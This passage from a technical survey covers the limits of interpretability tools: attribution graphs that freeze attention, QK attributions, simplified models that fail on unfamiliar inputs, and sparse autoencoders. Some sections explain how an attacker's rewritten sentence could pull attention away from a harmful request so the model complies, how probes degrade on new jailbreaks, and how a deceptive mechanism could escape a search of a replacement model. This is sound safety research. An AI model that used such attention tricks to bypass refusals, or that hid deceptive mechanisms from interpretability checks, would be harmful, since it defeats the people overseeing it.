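where aₛ is the activation of s, and w(s→t) adds up all the linear routes from s to t through the residual stream and the heads' OV circuits. The edges into a feature sum to its total input, apart from a constant. Suppose s has an activation of 3, a head gives its position an attention weight of 0.6, and the OV circuit turns each unit that arrives into 0.5 units of input for t. The edge is 3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.9. If s doubles, the frozen network predicts 1.8. In the real network, a stronger s might also attract more attention, and if the weight rose to 0.9, the contribution would be 2.7.

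The method works well when attention isn't the interesting part of the computation. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph has one path from the words "plays" and "sport" to sports in general, and another from Jordan's name to basketball. Suppressing the features on either path strongly affected the prediction of "basketball" but affected the other path less, as the graph implies.

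### Aunt Sally and the multiple-choice question

Ameisen and colleagues also report many prompts for which the missing attention makes the graphs "essentially useless". They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that begins "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally" and breaks off in the next sentence after another "Aunt". The model continued with "Sally". Edges in the graph run directly from the earlier "Sally" to the output, so the model evidently copied the name from there.

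The graph doesn't explain why the model read from that position. An induction head would read from it because "Sally" follows an earlier "Aunt", which matches the current word. The QK circuit computes that match, and the frozen network contains only the result. Elhage and colleagues could explain this step in their two-layer models, so Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their graph could count as a regression.

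In the other example, a user asks when World War II ended and offers the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answers B. The graph attributes this answer to features that are active on option B. The same kind of explanation would work equally well if the question had been about the end of the American Civil War and the answer had been C. The graph leaves out the important step, which is how the model identified 1945 as the right year. Manual investigation found three features that seem to mark correct answers, and interventions showed that they play a crucial role.

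Missing edges can also make an input look unimportant. In a graph for a prompt asking for the acronym of the National Digital Analytics Group, the word "National" has almost no influence on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly by changing where the model attends.

### Measurements of faithfulness

Ameisen and colleagues measured how well the graphs predict the effects of changes to the original model. On 20 prompts, they disabled each feature in turn and recorded how much the activations of later features changed. The size of this change had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph assigned to the disabled feature. The graphs are therefore fairly good at ranking effects by size, but the comparison ignored whether an effect was positive or negative.

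Ameisen and colleagues also keep the original model's attention patterns fixed in their perturbation experiments, which explains part of the agreement with the graph. They point out that this almost forces the direct effect of one feature on another to match the graph, so the test mainly shows whether effects continue along longer paths.

A second, broader experiment made the same small change to the residual stream of the frozen and original networks and compared the effects on later layers. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two networks had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. If two vectors have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.8, the squared distance between them is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4 times their squared length. The frozen network could therefore be getting the size of the effect about right and its direction wrong by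 about 37 degrees.

The errors grew over further layers. The direction became gradually less accurate, while errors in the size of the effect could become catastrophic, especially for replacement models with more features. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization denominators are the cause. These denominators don't adjust when a change lengthens the residual stream vector, so they also hide the effect of entropy neurons. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation by restoring the normalization and measuring the errors again.

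The comparison also kept attention fixed in both networks, so it measures the error from replacing the MLP layers and freezing normalization, but not the error from freezing attention.

### Interventions with attention running

Two papers from 2026 built graphs with frozen attention and then tested them on models whose attention could change. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) studied prompts such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They grouped the features in each graph by concept, then suppressed the features for one city, state or capital and amplified the corresponding features for another. Across 2,450 pairs of states, this made the model name the intended capital 72.8% of the time, compared with 0.7% for random features from the same layers.

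The graphs had identified features that still mattered when attention was free to change. Choosing features only by their influence in the graph was much less effective. With Dallas as the target, it succeeded for 6 of 49 states, while the concept groups succeeded for 40. The success rate also varied by topic and was only 18.9% for the first names of painters.

These rates count a pair as a success if any of seven combinations of features worked, including at a strength found by searching after the default failed. The comparison is fair because the random features had the same advantage. But the test only shows whether a strong intervention can redirect the model, which doesn't establish that the edges in the graph have the right size.

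In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) applied the method to FLUX.1[schnell], a text-to-image model. When asked for a white stop sign, the model tends to draw a red one. On eight prompts of this kind, it produced the requested colour in 36.2% of images. Suppressing its feature for red and three related features from the graph raised this to 82.1%. Suppressing three features that tend to be active together with the red one raised it to 76.7%, which was not significantly different from 82.1%, but destroyed the object more often (in 21.7% of images, compared with 13.8%).

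The interventions here also ran with real attention. But the graphs freeze attention and the normalization denominators, and Mazur and colleagues acknowledge that the graphs don't show why the model attends where it does.

### QK attributions

In July 2025 the Anthropic researchers published a partial repair. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, used the fact that an attention score, before the softmax, is a product of two residual stream vectors with a fixed matrix between them. If features with activations aᵢ and directions vᵢ make up the vector at the position that is reading, and features with activations bⱼ and directions uⱼ make up the vector at the position it reads from, then

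score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (vᵢᵀ W_QK uⱼ) + terms for biases and errors,

where W_QK = W_QᵀW_K, and the usual division by √d is left out. Each term is a *QK attribution*, the amount that one pair of features adds to the score. If aᵢ is 2, bⱼ is 3 and the matrix product is 0.5, the pair adds 3. The expression is *bilinear*, which means that it is linear in each of the two vectors when the other stays the same.

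An analyst also needs to know which heads carried an edge. The number of possible routes between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. With 12 heads per layer plus the direct route, there are 13⁵ = 371,293 routes through five layers. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by decomposing the residual stream into features at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer and they can calculate every head's share. However, their method gives up the linear treatment of the MLP layers, so its attributions through those layers are linear approximations that may hold only for the prompt under study.

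For the Aunt Sally prompt, the important heads combined a tendency to attend to names in general with a tendency to attend to names of aunts and uncles. Earlier heads had copied to "Sally" the information that the preceding word was "Aunt". Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the features for the name of an aunt or uncle, only at "Sally" and only inside the QK circuits of the relevant heads. The model then predicted generic aunt names instead of repeating "Sally".

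This required intervening on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. When Kamath and colleagues froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many to get the same effect. Their explanation is that other heads begin to attend to "Sally" once the first ones stop. Freezing attention prevents this, so someone who relied on the frozen network would underestimate how many heads they had to change to remove the behaviour.

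For the multiple-choice question, QK attributions supported the earlier guess. The relevant heads attend to features that mark a correct answer, and attend more strongly when the context involves a choice between options. Suppressing these features on option B and adding them to another option changed the model's answer. It remains unclear how the model computes the "correct answer" features, because errors in the decomposition hide the inputs from other tokens.

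In another example, the model's answer depends on which attention heads carry the information. The model says yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the features that lead to the answer receive strong inputs from the word "banana", and the small differences between those inputs don't explain the opposite answers. But one set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another set does when it doesn't. Swapping the colour features at the input to these heads turned a yes into a no. The same heads seem to check simple sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

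### Competition for attention

QK attributions explain individual attention scores, but the attention pattern depends on how the scores compare. Suppose the attributions fully account for a score of 4 at "Sally". If ten other positions each have a score of 0, softmax gives "Sally" a weight of 0.85. If one of those positions has a score of 7 instead, the weight falls to 0.05, although the explanation of the score at "Sally" is the same. Kamath and colleagues can calculate both positive and negative attributions for every position, but they have no automatic way to find the competing positions that matter.

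A disagreement about one-layer transformers shows how much competition can change. Elhage and colleagues described a one-layer attention-only model as a collection of bigrams and *skip-trigrams*, which they could read from its weights. A skip-trigram is a rule of the form "if A appeared earlier and the current token is Q, make T more likely". Critics objected that such a model can do things no such collection can.

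Their counterexample has only four possible texts: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The task is to predict the last letter. Suppose each earlier letter adds a fixed amount to the lead of T over F, and let a, b, c and d be those amounts, with any constant from the letter Q included in c and d. The four texts require

a + c > 0, a + d < 0, b + c < 0 and b + d > 0.

Adding the first and last conditions gives a + b + c + d > 0, while adding the middle two gives a + b + c + d < 0. No values satisfy both, so skip-trigrams can't solve the task.

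A single attention layer with two heads can compute the answer. The first head attends to B when it is present and writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to C or D, writing T for C and F for D. The second head attends to A when it is present and writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to C or D, writing F for C and T for D. In the text ACQ, only the first head writes anything, so the answer is T. In BCQ, the first head attends to B and only the second head writes anything, so the answer is F.

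Defenders of the original description reply that skip-trigrams compete for attention and were never meant to be independent. On this view, the weights contain the rules, but a reader has to work out which rules dominate in a given text. That is a reasonable way to understand the model, although it abandons the simpler description in which the rules' effects add together.

The example also shows that a frozen attention pattern can leave out an input's effect on the answer. In an attribution graph for ACQ, the only path to the answer runs from C to T. The letter A contributes nothing, because the first head ignores it and the second head copies nothing from it. Yet replacing A with B reverses the network's answer, whereas with the attention pattern frozen, the network would still answer T.

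### Saturated attention

Attribution patching lets attention respond, but only through its gradient. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) found that this can hide important components. When softmax gives one position nearly all the weight, small changes to the scores have almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero even though a large change can still move the attention elsewhere.

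Suppose an attention head splits its weight between two positions. The first position's score is 8 points higher, so its weight is 0.9997. If an intervention reverses that lead, the first position's weight falls to 0.0003. The gradient predicts a fall of only 0.005, which is about 190 times too small. An analyst who ranks components by this estimate would probably never examine the one responsible.

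Kramár and colleagues found many such misses in Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. The misses were especially common among queries and keys, and many of the missed components had large effects on attention. To fix this, the researchers calculate the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys adds less computation than running the model twice. A second fix deals with positive and negative effects that nearly cancel. In the case they plotted, the first fix accounted for most of the improvement.

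These results may help explain why removing layer normalization from GPT-2 did not make attribution patching more accurate, since the softmax was still there. Kramár and colleagues also replace random groups of components with low estimated effects and use the results to put a statistical limit on the size of any effect they missed. The limit applies only to the prompts they tested, but it is a rare case of bounding the error of a linear approximation instead of only reporting a correlation.

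### Frozen weights and fixed patterns

Training experiments provide evidence about which tasks need attention patterns that depend on the input. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of a Llama-style transformer. In one, they froze the matrices W_Q and W_K at their random starting values and trained everything else. In another, called MixiT, they gave each layer a random attention pattern that stayed the same for every input.

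| Task | Standard | Frozen query and key weights | Fixed pattern (MixiT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving a value from a list of pairs | 100% | 97.0% | 11.2% |
| Following a chain of repeated tokens | 99.99% | 96.7% | 48.6% |
| Modular addition | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Checking whether brackets balance | 95.8% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Sentiment of Yelp reviews | 90.6% | 90.9% | 92.6% |
| Loss on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |
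| Loss on educational web text | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.08 |

Freezing the weights hurt performance surprisingly little. The attention pattern still depends on the input, because the random matrices act on residual stream vectors that the rest of the network has learned to produce. Dong and colleagues found that induction heads formed even in this model. But its accuracy fell sooner than the standard model's as the lists in the retrieval task got longer.

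Fixing the attention pattern did not hurt performance on arithmetic, brackets or sentiment, but it reduced retrieval to chance level. MixiT retrieved the correct value 11.2% of the time, and picking a value at random from the lists, which contained up to 30 pairs, would be right about 13% of the time. On educational web text, MixiT's loss corresponds to a perplexity 2.8 times that of the standard model, compared with 1.1 times for the model with frozen weights.

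*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a similar result for a 160-million-parameter Pythia model that was trained further with its attention heads' weights frozen. When a passage appeared once in every 10,000 examples, the model still memorized 40 tokens of it on average, about 80% as many as when all weights could change. When the passage appeared once in every 50,000 examples, the model could not memorize it. Here too, the attention patterns continued to vary with the text.

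Attribution graphs fix the attention pattern rather than the weights, so neither of the frozen-weight results supports this kind of freezing. MixiT is closer because it also fixes the patterns, but its patterns are random, while a graph uses the pattern that a trained model produced for the same prompt. In a retrieval task, that pattern already points to the right item. MixiT's failure suggests that finding this item for each new input is most of the task, and the graph does not explain that part.

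### Sparse attention and attention replacements

Changing the model can make attention easier to explain. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained existing models further while penalising every connection between positions. They multiplied each attention weight by a gate of either 0 or 1, so most weights became exactly zero. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its connections, and OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, kept 0.44%. Loss rose only slightly, from 3.48 to about 3.50 for GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 for OLMo-7B.

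The sparse models were much easier to analyse. Explaining 90% of GPT-2's behaviour on a copying task took 9 heads instead of 61. In attribution graphs, explaining an edge to the same degree took on average 16.1 times fewer position pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads. Calculating which heads carried the edges took minutes per graph instead of hours.

These graphs still freeze every nonlinear step. The sparse models also keep some hidden competition between positions, because the published formula applies the softmax to all positions before the gates remove most of them. A position behind a closed gate passes no information on, but its score still lowers the weights of the others. As with the models that work without layer normalization, the explanations describe the altered model rather than the original.

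Another approach keeps the original model unchanged and trains a replacement for its attention layers, much as Ameisen and colleagues did for the MLP layers. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a replacement called Lorsa. In each attention layer of Pythia-160M, Lorsa replaces the 12 original heads with about 6,000 simple ones. Each simple head writes in a single direction, and only 64 are active at any token.

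He et al. found that about a quarter of these simple heads correspond to operations that the original model spreads over several heads. For example, a head that predicts "you" after a phrase seen earlier in the text was split almost equally between two of the original heads. A single original head can also take part in several unrelated operations. Explaining a behaviour by the QK circuit of one head may therefore be misleading, and QK attributions that work head by head have the same problem.

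Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes a tool that combines both kinds of replacement. It produces graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, with separate nodes for MLP features and Lorsa heads, and lists the pairs of features that made each Lorsa head attend to a position. The original graphs lacked these reasons for attention. But the new graphs rely on two substitutions instead of one, so the explanation can differ from the model in more places.

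### An attribution graph as a safety guarantee

Ameisen and colleagues present their graphs as hypotheses that researchers should check by intervening on the original model. Draye and colleagues also warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations. Treating a graph as a guarantee could lead to a serious mistake.

Suppose a developer wants to show that a model will refuse a harmful request whatever the user writes in the sentence before it. The graph for one such prompt has strong edges from the request to the refusal and none from the preceding sentence, so the developer concludes that the sentence has no influence. This is true in the frozen network and easy to prove. With the attention patterns fixed and no edges from the sentence, changing what the sentence's existing features contribute can't alter the refusal.

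In the real network, attention to the sentence reduces attention to the request. If a head attends to both, with a score of 3 for the request and 0 for the sentence, the request gets a weight of 0.95. If a weight of 1 would add 10 units to the refusal, the request adds 9.5. When an attacker rewrites the sentence to raise its score to 6, the request's weight falls to 0.05 and its contribution to 0.5, and the model may comply. The graph assigned the sentence no influence because it measures only what the sentence passes on, not how it changes the request's weight.

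Missing features can hide a risk as well. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling and capitalization, the model refused, but almost every graph node on the scrambled words was an error term. The graph could not show what caused the refusal, so it would not help predict whether the model would also refuse the request with a different spelling.

A correlation of 0.72 doesn't help either, because an attacker needs only one influential feature that the graph ranks low. A guarantee would need a limit on how much the attention weights can change. Without information about the scores, the request's weight can be anything from 0 to 1, so its contribution lies between 0 and 10 units, which is correct but useless. If a verifier could prove that no permitted sentence scores above 1 and that the request's score stays at 3, the weight would be at least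 0.88 and the contribution at least 8.8 units. This bound would be a sound relaxation of the attention pattern and would hold for the real head as well as the frozen one.

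## Tests of simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

GPT-2 XL without layer normalization matched the original on nearly all text but had enormous losses on three unusual sequences. Other simplifications can fail similarly. Researchers usually fit a simplified network to one set of inputs and test it on similar ones, but it may behave differently from the original on other inputs. Safety arguments often concern unfamiliar inputs, since developers can observe what a model does on familiar ones.

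In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, simplified them with common interpretability tools, and compared each simplified network with its original on familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

### Balanced brackets

Friedman and colleagues' main task uses sentences of brackets, such as `( [ ] ) { }`, in which every bracket closes in the right order. There are 20 types of bracket, and in training at most 10 are open at once. The number of open brackets at a position is its *depth*. To close a bracket correctly, the network must find the most recent one that is still open. They scored the network only on closing brackets at least ten positions away from their matching opening brackets.

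The networks had two layers with one attention head each, and learned from 200,000 sentences. Each of the four test sets contained 20,000 more:

| Test set | Sentences | Accuracy of the original networks |
|---|---|---|
| Seen structure | Patterns of opening and closing from the training set, with different bracket types | 100% |
| Unseen structure, short | New patterns of up to 32 tokens | Almost 100% |
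| Unseen structure, long | New patterns of more than 32 tokens | Almost 100% |
| Unseen depth | Brackets nested up to 20 deep | About 75% |

The trained networks resembled a human-written algorithm for this task. The first layer computes the depth at each position, and the second attends to the most recent opening bracket at the current depth. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's queries and keys, which determine where it attends. One method, singular value decomposition (SVD), keeps only the directions along which these vectors vary most. Another groups the vectors into clusters and replaces each vector with the centre of its cluster. The researchers fitted both methods to 1,000 training sentences.

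On seen structures, a simplified network that kept only 4 of the original's 32 dimensions made nearly the same predictions as the original. On unseen structures, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. Simplifying by clustering produced a similar gap. Someone who studied only the simplified networks would have underestimated how accurate the originals are on new sentences.

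A third simplification, which gave all the attention to the highest-scoring position and required no fitting to data, erred in the other direction. It matched the original on seen and unseen structures but was slightly more accurate on deeper sentences. The original sometimes gave the correct bracket the most attention and still failed because it also attended to others. If the correct bracket gets a weight of 0.4 and two brackets of another type get 0.3 each, the wrong type gets 0.6 in total. Giving all the attention to the top position removes this error, so the simplified network looks safer than the real one.

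Sentences with seen structures are an unusually easy test because they are short. Long structures rarely occur twice, so these sentences have at most 30 tokens. In an appendix, Friedman and colleagues also tested new sentences from the training distribution, nearly all of which had unseen structures. The results were almost identical to those for long unseen structures. The simplified networks therefore also departed from the originals on typical sentences of the kind they were fitted to. Length can't explain the whole gap between seen and unseen structures, since agreement was also worse on the short unseen ones.

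### The detail that SVD discarded

When a simplified network attended to the wrong bracket on the short unseen structures, that bracket was usually an even number of positions too early. This happened because one of the strongest patterns in the queries and keys is whether a depth is odd or even. That pattern rules out many candidates, but distinguishing depth 1 from depth 3 takes finer detail, some of which was lost in the simplification.

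In the unfinished sentence `( [ { [ ]`, the depths are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 3, so the network has to close the curly bracket, which opened at depth 3. Knowing only that the depth is odd rules out both square brackets but leaves the round and curly ones. A simplified network that cannot distinguish depth 1 from depth 3 may attend to the round bracket and predict `)` instead of `}`. In a shallower sentence such as `( [ ] { } [ ] { } [ ]`, only the round bracket opened at an odd depth, so failing to distinguish those depths makes no difference.

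SVD ranks directions by how much the vectors vary along them, which can differ from how much the network's predictions depend on them. Suppose a vector takes the values 3 and −3 along one direction and 0.3 and −0.3 along another. Keeping only the first direction preserves 99% of the variance but removes everything the network encodes in the second.

Friedman and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The network may represent unfamiliar depths along directions that hardly vary in the training sentences, in which case fitting the simplification to deeper sentences should help. Alternatively, the important detail may be present in training but weak, in which case more varied data might not be enough to preserve it.

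### Computer code and simple instructions

Friedman and colleagues also trained four-layer transformers to predict the next character in Java functions, then simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified networks agreed with the originals more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go, and the gap was especially large when the network had to repeat a word from earlier in the function. Reducing one head, which seemed to be an induction head, from 64 dimensions to 16 lowered agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. These figures count only characters that the original predicted correctly, so every disagreement was an error by the simplified network.

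However, there was no visible gap on Java functions with deeper nesting. Friedman and colleagues suspect that human-written code contains other clues to the right bracket, so the network depends less on precise attention.

Simplification also held up in a task that translates instructions such as "turn thrice" into a series of commands. The test used the verb "jump" in combinations that had not appeared in training. The original network was about 99% accurate, and the simplified networks agreed with it as often as they did on familiar instructions. Earlier research had found that networks that succeed at this test represent "jump" much like other verbs, so directions fitted to those verbs would also apply to "jump". Agreement was slightly but consistently lower when the outputs were longer than any in training.

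All these networks are tiny, and the experiments simplified only one component at a time. Simplifying a whole circuit could produce larger gaps.

### Sparse autoencoders on new jailbreaks

For large language models, researchers often use learned dictionaries instead of SVD. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. A *transcoder* uses the same kind of dictionary to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. The replacement models used to build attribution graphs have transcoders that can write to several layers. All of these learn from a sample of text, so they too may fail on text that differs from that sample.

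In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on a safety task. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to recognise harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. The training prompts included four jailbreaks, while the unfamiliar prompts came from other datasets and included two new ones. A probe on the model's own activations was almost perfect on familiar and unfamiliar prompts.

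Smith and colleagues then trained probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the same activations. On a scale where 1 is perfect, this lowered performance by 0.0018 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, a loss 27 times as large. A developer who tested only familiar prompts would therefore have seen almost no loss. Training the SAE further on chat data reduced the loss on unfamiliar prompts only to 0.039.

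This is strong evidence that the SAE is less adequate for this task on unfamiliar prompts, although it covers one concept at one layer of one model. Some of the decline may come from the probe rather than from missing information, since a probe trained on reconstructions could learn to rely on cues that fail on new jailbreaks.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked for features that indicate whether a question is answerable. On familiar data, the best features were about 80% accurate, compared with 90% for linear probes. A few features matched the probes on an unfamiliar dataset, but performance varied greatly between datasets.

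### How far dictionaries drift on new text

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) offer a geometric explanation in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*. On new text, a model's activations may lie along different directions from those its dictionary learned to cover. Suppose the dictionary covers one direction and the activations on familiar text all lie along it. If the activations on new text lie at 30 degrees to that direction, projecting them onto it loses a quarter of their squared length.

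In general, let P be the projection onto the main directions the dictionary covers, and Q the projection onto the main directions the model uses on new text. Lim and colleagues define the *faithfulness gap* as Δ = ‖Q − P‖, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. They proved that

c₁Δ² ≤ extra projection loss ≤ c₂Δ²,

where the constants depend on how unevenly the activations spread over the directions. The projection loss is the average squared length lost in this way, and the extra loss is measured against the best possible set of directions of the same size.

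The theorem bounds projection loss, which isn't the same as faithfulness to the model's computation. When Lim and colleagues rotated a dictionary for GPT-2 Small to close the gap completely, the explanation got worse by one measure. That measure, of how much the output depends on the 32 most important features, fell from 0.74 to 0.44. It rose to 0.96 only after they also refitted the dictionary to the new activations.

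They also tested SAEs and transcoders for GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B on recent web text, financial filings and prompts designed to induce hallucinations. Replacing one layer's activations with the unadapted reconstructions changed the model's loss by only 0.009 to 0.047, and the largest of these changes alters the typical probability of the correct token by about 5%. By this standard, the SAEs and transcoders performed fairly well. But the main comparison covers only unfamiliar text, so it can't show how much worse they performed there than on familiar text.

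Adapting the dictionary to about 2,000 unlabelled activations reduced the change in loss for GPT-2's transcoder on the hallucination prompts from 0.047 to 0.001. For an SAE on the larger Llama-3.1-8B, the change in loss fell only from 0.065 to 0.060. Adaptation also requires examples of the new text, which a developer may not have before a problem appears.

*FaithfulSAE* (2025) proposed training SAEs on text the model itself generates, after finding that the faithfulness of SAEs trained on web text was unstable across datasets. In Lim and colleagues' tests on hallucination prompts, this training reduced the change in loss for GPT-2's SAE from 0.041 to 0.028 but increased it for Pythia's from 0.025 to 0.051.

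*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports the highest agreement for a complete replacement model. On prompts for agent-memory tasks, a transcoder-based replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time. This is far higher than the 50% for Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer model, but Ameisen and colleagues tested only harder tokens. The 98.7% is encouraging for agent-memory tasks, but it doesn't show that the replacement generalizes, because there is no comparison on other kinds of text.

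### A certificate that passes through an SAE

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, use measurements of this kind to certify an upper bound on the original model's average loss. They replace one layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction and measure the resulting loss on held-out text. The bound is the sum of this loss, the average difference between the two models' losses, and allowances for sampling error and for features missing from the calibration text.

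At layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, the bound was 7.9 bits per token, compared with 17.0 for guessing uniformly, which is like narrowing the choice from 128,000 tokens to about 240. But the model with the reconstruction chose the same most likely token as the original only 67% of the time. At layer 20, the two agreed on only 36% of tokens, although the bound was still informative at 12.6 bits.

The certificate covers the original model because it includes the transfer gap in average loss. But it assumes that future text comes from the same distribution as the held-out text, so it gives no assurance about a new jailbreak. Even on familiar text, a good average can hide rare failures. Measuring the original model directly also gives a tighter bound of 5.5 bits. Deriving the bound through the SAE is meant to test the SAE, but a valid certificate is a weak test if the two models can disagree on a third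 of tokens and still pass.

### The right outputs from the wrong mechanism

A dictionary can reproduce a layer's outputs on its training data through a different computation. Olah (2025) gives an example in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, a note he describes as very preliminary. The original network takes the absolute value of each input separately. A transcoder trained on random inputs learned this correctly. When 5% of the training examples were the same point, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), the transcoder also learned a feature that detected that point and produced its whole output. The sparsity penalty favours this shortcut because it uses one active feature instead of three.

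Suppose that feature adds ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) to each of the first three outputs and no other feature is active. At the repeated point, which the transcoder memorized, all three outputs are correctly 1. If x₁ falls to 0.7, the original gives 0.7, 1 and 1, but the transcoder gives 0.7 for all three.

Olah proposes training the transcoder to match the original's derivatives as well as its outputs. At the repeated point, changing x₁ affects only the first output of the original but all three outputs of the memorizing feature, so matching derivatives penalises the shortcut. In the toy model, this eliminated the memorizing feature but left some other features slightly distorted.

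Transcoders that write to several layers can fail in another way. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) describes a hand-built network with four inputs, a, b, c and d, each 1 or −1. The first layer computes whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d. The second layer computes whether both are true. A transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced every output perfectly but skipped the second step. Its first-layer features worked like a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. The training penalty favors this because it rises less when an active feature writes to another layer than when a new feature activates.

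The two models agree on all 16 of those inputs, but other inputs might reveal the difference between them. If a is 3, b is −1 and c equals d, the original's first layer outputs 3 for the first check, which is enough by itself to trigger the second layer. The training does not force the lookup table to do the same. A commenter on the work proposed testing such inputs. The reply was that the idea was interesting, but that two different mechanisms can also agree on every input.

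### A search that finds no deception

Barez and colleagues call this the *proxy fidelity problem*. Suppose researchers search a replacement model for circuits that produce deception and find none. This result supports a conclusion only about the replacement, not about whether the original model is safe. The original could contain a deceptive mechanism that the replacement lacks, even if both give the same answers in every test.

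Training a dictionary on ordinary text penalizes it very little for leaving out a rarely used mechanism. If deception depends on a direction that is active on one token in ten million, a training sample of 100 million tokens would contain about ten examples. Even if the direction's contribution were as large as a typical activation, leaving it out would add only 0.00001% of the typical squared length to the average reconstruction error, so the dictionary could score extremely well without any feature for deception.

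### Interchange interventions

Barez and colleagues suggest testing replacement models with *interchange interventions*, a method developed by Geiger and colleagues to check whether an internal quantity in the explanation has the same causal role as its supposed counterpart in the original network. As in activation patching, a researcher copies part of the network's activations from one run into another, but then compares the new output with the explanation's prediction.

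In the bracket task, for example, the depth after `( [ { [ ]` is 3 and the network should predict `}`. After `( [ ]`, the depth is 1. If a certain part of the second layer's query encodes the depth, copying that part from the second run into the first should make the network predict `)`, which closes the bracket that opened at depth 1. If the query encodes only whether the depth is odd or even, the copy should change nothing, because 1 and 3 are both odd. The intervention can therefore distinguish the two explanations even when they predict the same output on each original input.

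To test a replacement model, a researcher makes the corresponding swap in both models and compares the results. The researcher repeats this for many pairs of inputs and calculates the share of swaps on which the models agree. Barez and colleagues also suggest using this agreement as a training objective, so that the replacement learns to respond to interventions as the original does.

The result still depends on which inputs and quantities the researcher chooses. A replacement could pass on familiar prompts and fail on new ones, so the pairs should include unfamiliar inputs. If the replacement contains no deceptive mechanism, there is no feature to swap. The researcher could instead swap the reconstruction error, the part of the original's activation that the dictionary leaves out. If this changes the original's answer from honest to deceptive, something important lies outside the dictionary.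 If it never does, that is evidence against a missing mechanism on the tested pairs, but such a mechanism could still respond to an untested input. Barez and colleagues therefore also call for a theoretical limit on how much the internal computations of two models can differ when the reconstruction error is small.
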